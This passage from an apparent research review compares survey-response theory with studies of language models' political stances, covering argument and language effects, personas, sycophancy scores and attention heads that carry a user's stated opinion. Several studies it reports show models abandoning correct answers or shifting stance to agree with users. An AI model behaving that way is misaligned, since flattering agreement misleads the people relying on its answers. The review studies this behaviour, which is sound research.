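### Asking people what came to mind

Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 Americans to observe considerations directly. Respondents were interviewed in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main phrases of each question before answering it. Coders marked each remark as liberal, conservative or neither.

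*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), an early report on the survey, found that about two thirds of respondents made remarks on both sides of an issue over the two interviews. The later paper also counted two-sided comments and complaints that the question was hard as signs of ambivalence. By that measure, about three quarters of those who spoke before answering were ambivalent, compared with 36 to 48 percent of those who spoke afterwards.

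People's remarks also predicted their answers, with a correlation of about .40 when the remarks came first and at least .67 when they came afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to coding errors, but people may also use their remarks to justify an answer they have just given.

The next table shows how many of the people who explained their answers afterwards gave the same answer in both interviews, with the size of each group in brackets.

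| Remarks over both interviews | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 50% (7) | 59% (11) | 57% (7) |
| All on one side | 91% (63) | 87% (54) | 96% (71) |

This is what the theory predicts, but the evenly divided groups are tiny, and the test is partly circular because someone who changes sides and justifies each answer will give reasons on both sides, whatever caused the change. The comparison is fairer for people who spoke before answering. Among them, stability rose from 54–63 percent to 73–88 percent. Conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted instability, which Zaller and Feldman take as a sign that people are often unaware of their own conflicts.

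Less informed people gave less stable answers when they thought about a question first, contrary to the prediction that doing so would bring more considerations to mind and make answers steadier. On job guarantees, their answers in the two interviews correlated at .45, compared with .68 for similar people who answered straight away. The comparison was flawed, because only the people who answered straight away could say they had no interest in the issue, and 38 percent of the less informed people in that group gave no opinion. Still, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues also found that giving reasons can make people's reported attitudes less reliable. Twenty years later, Zaller wrote that he did not believe he had fully explained why answers are unstable.

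### How far a model resembles such a person

A model's probabilities behave much like a person's store of considerations. At a temperature of 1, a model that supports a policy 80 percent of the time is as steady as a person who answers from a single consideration, drawn at random from a store in which 80 percent favor the policy. Halving the temperature raises the model's support to 94 percent, which is how often the person would support the policy after averaging five considerations.

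In a model, however, the randomness enters at a different point. When a model answers the same prompt with one word, only the random choice of that word varies between runs, so no new reason has come to mind. A model that writes out its reasons first is more like a survey respondent, because the reasons vary between runs and the answer depends on them. A researcher could code those reasons as the 1987 survey did and check whether they predict the answer. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards would be less useful, because it could make up a justification for the answer it had already given.

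The other half of the theory is that context makes some reasons salient. Testing this requires adding content to the prompt, whereas tests of rewording consistency only reword the question or reorder its options.

### Arguments and languages

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested whether nine models kept the same stance on 24 issues when the prompt changed. Most of the issues were international, such as the status of Crimea and China's policies in Tibet. Each model first answered three paraphrases of a direct question, and its majority answer counted as its stance. The researchers then added a brief argument against that stance, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it into the languages of the countries involved.

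In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model's stance stayed the same under every change tested. Mistral 7B changed its stance on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. No model changed its stance that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. The table covers the seven models that could answer the translated questions, and its percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

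| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed |
|---|---|
| Argument against the model's stance | 27 of 168 (16%) |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 of 168 (15%) |
| Reversed question | 15 of 168 (9%) |
| Local language | 30 of 126 (24%) |

If the models were weighing reasons, a one-sided argument should have changed more stances than a balanced pair. The seven models in the table changed about the same number in both cases, though Mistral 7B, which is not in the table, changed 14 stances after opposing arguments and eight after balanced ones. The prompts with arguments also changed the form of some questions, for example by asking "who's justified?" and listing two countries. The models ran at a temperature of 0.9, and the study did not repeat the direct questions as a control, so some of the changes in every row are probably due to chance.

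Individual replies can fit the theory well. When asked directly whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, GPT-5 answered yes and listed unemployment and corruption as secondary causes. After a short counterargument, it answered no, gave those grievances as the main cause and called democracy a "prominent banner". The two replies used much the same facts but weighted them differently.

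Language had the largest effect, although a stance on a two-language issue had two chances to count as changed, one for each translation. On the seven issues between countries with different languages, stances reversed from one language to the other in 18 of 49 cases (36.7 percent). In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. The study's explanation is that Greek and Turkish texts tend to argue for their own sides, and a prompt in either language makes the model rely more on texts in that language. The proposed mechanism closely resembles salience. But a question in Turkish also suggests that the user is Turkish, so a model that tells people what they want to hear would give the same answers.

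In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) had four models rate the 62 statements of the Political Compass, with and without a GPT-4-written argument for or against each one. Kaur averaged ten runs per statement, using different paraphrases of the prompt. The scores below run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
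| Command R | −.38 | .39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 | .39 | .35 | −.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −.31 | .57 | .07 |
| Mistral | −.28 | .79 | −.58 |

Six of the eight shifts were toward the argument. DeepSeek barely reacted to supporting arguments. Llama agreed more after an argument of either kind, so Llama's answers may have depended partly on simply seeing an argument. When the opposing argument came in a second message, after Llama had answered, its average fell to −.62. Arguments hardly changed the answers to some statements, including one that no one can feel naturally homosexual, but easily changed the answers to others, such as the claim that charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does. People should likewise be harder to sway when their considerations are one-sided than when they are mixed, although Kaur attributes some of the models' rigidity to safety training.

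Kaur interprets the shifts as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. But the single prompts presented each argument only as one for or against the claim, without indicating that the user believed it. Kaur also reports that an argument's strength affected how often models moved toward it, which is easier to explain if they respond to its content. Their response may still be disproportionate, since simulated citizens react to arguments several times as strongly as real people do.

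### Personas and labels

A persona can also supply considerations. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models complete the Political Compass as each of 200,000 invented personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most results stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but they spread more widely in larger models. The share of the compass covered rose from 35 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 49 percent for the 70B version, and from 14 percent for the small version of Qwen 2.5 to 37 percent for the large one.

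Zaller and Feldman describe a similar effect in people. Roman Catholics gave answers closer to church doctrine after being reminded of their religion. The reminder worked because they were already Catholics. A persona, however, tells the model whose answer to give, so a shift in its answer under a persona is weak evidence that the model's own answer was open to change.

In other experiments they cite, asking people to place themselves between liberal and conservative made their later answers more consistent with one another, but only if they already leaned to one side. A researcher could run a closer parallel by asking a model that question first, without giving it a persona, and seeing whether its answers on separate issues become more constrained.

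Bernardelle and colleagues also added explicit labels to the personas. The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction on both axes, but "left-libertarian" moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. Qwen 2.5 7B moved 2.83 points to the right, further than the 1.59 points it moved under the right-authoritarian label. Perhaps the word "libertarian", which in the United States usually implies support for free markets, outweighed the word "left". The shift would then reflect a loose association between words rather than a weighing of reasons or obedience to the prompt.

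### Reasons or the user

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese in which a language model played the user and discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants. In some conversations the simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, and in others it only debated. The median assistant ended up on the user's side, whichever side that was, on 50 percent of topics when the user asked for an opinion and on 79 percent when the user debated.

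The increase suggests that arguments have more effect than a declared position, but users who asked for an opinion also argued for their side, so neither condition tested agreement alone. Nogueira and colleagues add that how well the user argued seemed to matter only when the assistant already had an opinion. Zaller and Feldman would expect a divided respondent to change answers easily, but an assistant with no view of its own might also go along with the user.

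*SWAY* (2026) separates these cases by whether the prompt adds new content. A model that changes its answer because of a compelling argument is behaving rationally, while one that does so because the user sounds certain is yielding to social pressure. Its score for sycophancy is

S = log((P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ))

where *P*₊ is how often the model takes a position when the user leans toward it, *P*₋ is how often it does so when the user leans away, and *τ* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a model supports a policy 80 percent of the time with a favourable user and 40 percent with an unfavourable one, the score is about .69 in natural logarithms. If the user's stance makes no difference, it is 0.

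Researchers could compute the same score for arguments that nobody in the conversation endorses, and then set the user against the argument.

| Added to the prompt | If the model responds to reasons | If the model follows the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user supports the policy and gives no reason | Little change | More support |
| An argument for the policy, with no sign of the user's view | More support | Little change |
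| The user supports the policy but quotes an argument against it | Less support | More support |

The considerations account describes the model poorly if bare or irrelevant statements of agreement change its answers as much as relevant arguments do. If the account is right, a strong argument should also have more effect than a weak one on the same side.

The theory can partly account for the effects of other people's opinions. Zaller and Feldman report that Americans supported a policy more when told in the question that President Johnson favoured it, and they treat the endorsement as one more consideration. A user's opinion might work in the same way, but the effect of an endorsement should depend on who gives it. Someone who distrusted Johnson would presumably have become less favourable to the policy. The theory does not describe a model that moves toward every user's opinion, whichever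 side the user takes.

### Tracing a change of stance inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's internal activity for the cause of a shift in its answers. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one prompt into its processing of another. They gave four small models policy statements and negated or grammatically rearranged versions of them. Copying the output of a middle or late layer, at the last position before the answer, from the original statement into the processing of the altered one often restored the original distribution of answers.

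That result shows where the shift can be undone, but the shift may have begun elsewhere. By the late layers, the last position already contains most of the model's answer, so copying it copies the old answer too. Huang and colleagues also changed only the wording or reversed the meaning, and added no arguments.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, come closer to separating the user's influence from the rest of the answer. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last position in the text at around layer 12, while the answer emerged only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. Switching them off removed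 most of the false agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without a stated opinion. In the two other models, more heads carried the opinion. The question "Are you sure?", which names no alternative, worked through different heads, so models follow the user through more than one mechanism.

Nobody has yet combined this method with political arguments. A researcher could find the heads that carry a political opinion when a user states it without arguments, switch them off, and then present arguments without attributing them to anyone. If the arguments still changed the model's answers, they would be working through something other than those heads. If the shifts disappeared, the heads might carry any answer supported in the prompt, regardless of who supports it. The researcher would therefore also have to attribute the same opinion to a stranger and check whether the same heads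 carry it.
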